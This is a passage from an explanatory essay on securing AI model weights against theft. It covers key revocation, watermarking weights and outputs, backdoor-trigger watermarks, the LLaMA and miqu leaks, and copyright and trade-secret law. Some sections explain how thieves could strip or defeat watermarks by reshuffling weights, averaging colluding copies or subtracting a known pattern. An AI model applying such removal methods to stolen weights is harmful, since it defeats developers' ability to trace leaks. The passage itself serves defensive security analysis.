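| The decrypted weights | Nothing that affects the thief's copy | The whole model |

Destroying the old key is the most complete remedy in the table, because it makes the stolen file permanently useless. Moving to a new key isn't enough, because a thief can store the encrypted weight file and wait for someone to mishandle the old key. Naor and colleagues describe a similar weakness in broadcasting, where a revoked subscriber can record encrypted programmes and open them years later with a newly acquired key.

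If the model runs in an enclave on a customer's premises, the developer can refuse to send keys for later models to a machine it no longer trusts, much as AACS does with later discs. The developer can replace a model on a phone when it updates the app, but anyone who saved the old file still has it.

A stolen copy doesn't get the safety corrections that the developer makes to its hosted model, and a thief who wanted dangerous instructions wouldn't install those corrections anyway. But the thief also misses other improvements, so the copy slowly falls behind the hosted model.

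### The next model as the new title

A film studio recovers from a leaked key by releasing its next films under new keys. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is to release its next model. A studio may release dozens of films a year, and new keys add almost nothing to the cost of each. A developer releases far fewer models, and a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

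The next model may also have much in common with the stolen one. Developers often make a new version of a model by training the old one further, whereas decrypting one film reveals nothing about the next. If the changes are small, the thief needs to steal only the difference between the two versions and add it to the copy they already have. This difference may compress to a fraction of the full file, as with the adapters described earlier. An egress cap designed to stop terabytes from leaving would then offer little protection. A developer whose model has been stolen would be safer training its successor from scratch, or at least treating the difference file as a separate secret.

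### Marking each copy

A forensic watermark can show whose copy of a model leaked, but it can't stop anyone from using the stolen model. Keeping track of the copies is easy because there are few authorised holders. A ten-bit mark is enough to tell 1,000 customers apart, and a developer with a handful of partners can keep a list by hand of which partner has which mark.

Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit mark in a single layer of a language model. The mark recorded when and where that copy of the layer was made, down to the data centre or server. They spread it over many randomly chosen weights, changing each one very slightly.

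In simplified form, the developer hides one bit by picking R weights and a secret pattern of plus and minus signs. The developer adds a small amount γ to each weight with a plus and subtracts it from each weight with a minus, or does the reverse if the bit is 0. To read the bit, the developer multiplies each weight by its sign and adds up the results. The mark contributes R × γ to the total. The weights' own values mostly cancel out and leave random noise of about σ × √R, where σ is the typical size of a weight. Brown and colleagues set γ = 6σ/√R, so

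signal / noise = (R × γ) / (σ × √R) = 6

With a million weights, γ is only 0.6% of the size of a typical weight, yet the bit stands out clearly.

Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on one A100 processor. To help it survive retraining, Brown and colleagues set it at right angles to the direction in which a sample of training text would push the weights. They then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of the hidden bits were wrong afterwards, and the mark included enough spare bits to correct them, so they recovered all 128 bits.

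This is a mild test. When the same researchers simulated a theft, they retrained a compressed model on a billion tokens, about 800 times as many as in this test. They also did not test the mark against deliberate removal. The arithmetic above suggests that a crude attempt would fail, because reducing the ratio from 6 to 1 with random noise would take noise almost six times as large as the weights, which would ruin the model. But a thief who learned the secret pattern could subtract the mark without damaging the model.

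### Marks in the order of the weights

A developer can also give customers copies with different numbers that behave identically. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes doing this by reordering or rescaling parts of a large model, which needs no training. Take the two matrices from the earlier example:

A = [2, 0; 1, 3]  and  B = [1, 1; 0, 2]

For the input (1, 2), they give (2, 7) and then (9, 14). A second customer could receive a copy in which the two middle numbers have changed places:

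A″ = [1, 3; 2, 0]  and  B″ = [1, 1; 2, 0]

This copy gives (7, 2) and then the same answer, (9, 14). Twenty middle numbers can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, so the owner can hand out many different copies.

If two customers try to hide the source by averaging their copies, they get A = [1.5, 1.5; 1.5, 1.5] and B = [1, 1; 1, 1]. With the same input, the averaged model gives (9, 9), which is wrong. Order-based marks are useful against careless leakers, but a single thief who knows about them can remove the mark by randomly shuffling the middle numbers again, which takes almost no computation and leaves the answers unchanged. The developer could probably still prove the model was theirs, but not which customer had leaked it.

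### When several holders combine their copies

The marks that Brown and colleagues used don't stop customers from averaging their copies, because the copies are nearly identical. If two customers' copies have random 128-bit marks in the same weights, the marks will agree on about 64 bits by chance. Averaging leaves these bits intact and cancels the others, where one copy has +γ and the other has −γ.

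A developer with a list of all the marks can still identify both customers. The 64 readable bits match each of them perfectly, while the chance that they all match an innocent customer is

2⁻⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²⁰

With more customers involved, fewer bits survive. If k of them average their copies, they all agree on about

128 / 2^(k−1) bits

Five customers who averaged their copies would leave eight bits intact, and an innocent customer would match all eight with a probability of 1 in 256. This is too weak for an accusation, although the partly cancelled bits would provide some further evidence. Recruiting five conspirators is much easier among millions of film viewers than among ten banks, so the small number of holders helps tracing. Besides averaging their copies, conspirators can compare them to see where the marks differ and change those weights on purpose.

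Even a perfectly readable mark identifies only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. An intruder may have stolen the copy from a customer who did nothing wrong. The customer may also point out that the developer knew every mark and could have been the one who leaked the copy. The developer would need access logs and other evidence to establish who was responsible.

### When the developer can't see the file

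The developer needs the leaked file to read a mark in the weights, but a thief who offers the model as an online service exposes only its answers. To prepare for this case, a developer can train the model to give unusual answers to secret questions, as in the OML 1.0 scheme described earlier. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) tested how well such marks survive further training in image classifiers, where the secret questions were pictures. Some marks weakened, especially those that used ordinary pictures with text added. Marks that used pictures unrelated to the training data tended to last better.

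A developer can also watermark the text a model writes by slightly favouring certain words in a secret pattern. A student model trained on this text can pick up the same preference. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* reports that this preference was in some cases detectable even when only 5% of the student's fine-tuning text carried the watermark, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. This could help prove distillation, which leaves no stolen weights to examine.

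None of these methods helps against a state that keeps the model to itself, because the developer sees neither the file nor its answers.

### LLaMA and miqu

In February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA. It sent the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta sent takedown requests, and the code-sharing site GitHub removed a program that downloaded the files, but people kept sharing the weights elsewhere.

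Meta did not publicly identify the source of the leak. In July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. This meant giving up on keeping the weights secret, which suited Meta because the company didn't depend on selling access to its models.

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Users who tried it noticed that it resembled the French company Mistral's own model. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old Mistral model, which the company had built by retraining Llama 2.

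Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the employee. Mistral did not press for the files to come down; Mensch only suggested that the uploader might credit the company. Users soon converted the files back to a 16-bit format and built new models from them. Mensch played down the loss, saying that Mistral had made good progress since. The following month, the company released a stronger model, Mistral Large, as a hosted service and did not publish the weights.

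In both cases the leak came through people who had received the weights from the developer, and the developer could not recall the files. Mistral was in a better position because the stolen model was already old and a replacement was nearly ready.

### Laws against breaking the lock

The American Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 and several European directives forbid breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works or distributing tools for doing so. A film company can therefore sue the maker of a program that breaks these locks without proving that anyone used it to pirate a film.

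These laws have a mixed record. American courts barred a magazine's website from posting DeCSS, the program that decrypted DVDs. But Anderson recounts that injunctions only made people spread it more widely, including on T-shirts and in songs. Norway prosecuted Jon Johansen, who had helped write the program, and a court acquitted him on appeal in 2003.

The law worked better against pirates who ran a business. Chris Cary sold forged Sky smartcards through a company in Ireland, where this was not yet illegal. Sky's consultants placed a spy in his Dublin office, and the spy copied documents showing that he really ran the operation from Britain. Sky prosecuted him privately and won. When Cary absconded from an open prison, Sky's detectives tracked him down in New Zealand.

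A company that sells access to stolen weights would be a similar target, since it needs customers and expensive hardware. Individuals are rarely worth suing. Anderson makes the same point about ordinary software, where copyright owners found it worthwhile to pursue large firms but not to sue individuals for a few dollars.

### Who owns a trillion numbers

The DMCA's ban on bypassing technical protections applies only to works protected by copyright, and it is unsettled whether model weights qualify. American copyright requires a human author. A developer's staff choose the training data and the design, but an automatic process sets the individual weights. The cost of training doesn't strengthen the developer's claim, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that effort alone doesn't create copyright.

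Copyright protects compiled programs, but developers may find it harder to claim for weights, even though both are long lists of numbers produced by a machine. A compiler translates text that a programmer wrote, while training draws largely on other people's texts, so the developer's own creative contribution is harder to find in the weights. DMCA takedown notices, which can remove a leaked file from a website within days, depend on a copyright claim. A host may comply to avoid trouble, but the uploader could contest the notice.

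Trade secret law suits weights better than copyright does because it doesn't require a human author. It covers information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer can use it against a thief, an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement, or a competitor who knowingly uses stolen weights. It offers less protection for models on phones, because American law lets people take apart a product they obtained legally, unless a contract forbids it.

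The main weakness of trade secret law is that protection ends once the information is widely known. The organisation that licensed the DVD scheme sued Andrew Bunner, who had posted DeCSS online, for revealing its trade secrets. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an order against him because the information had already spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. A developer whose weights reach thousands of strangers could have the same problem. The person who leaked them would still be liable for the damage, but could hardly pay for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer therefore has the best chance of getting an effective court order before many people have downloaded the file.

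If the owner sues a thief who has kept the weights private, the thief is exposed and has less to lose by publishing them. Revoking a device key that an attacker has kept secret carries a similar risk.

Copyright and trade secret law are of little use against a foreign state. The developer first has to discover the theft and prove who was behind it. Even then, states have broad immunity from lawsuits in other countries' courts, and they seldom hand over their own intelligence officers. In 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking into US companies and stealing trade secrets, but the officers were in China, where American authorities couldn't arrest them. Sanctions and diplomatic pressure may punish a state for a theft, but they can't force it to delete the weights.
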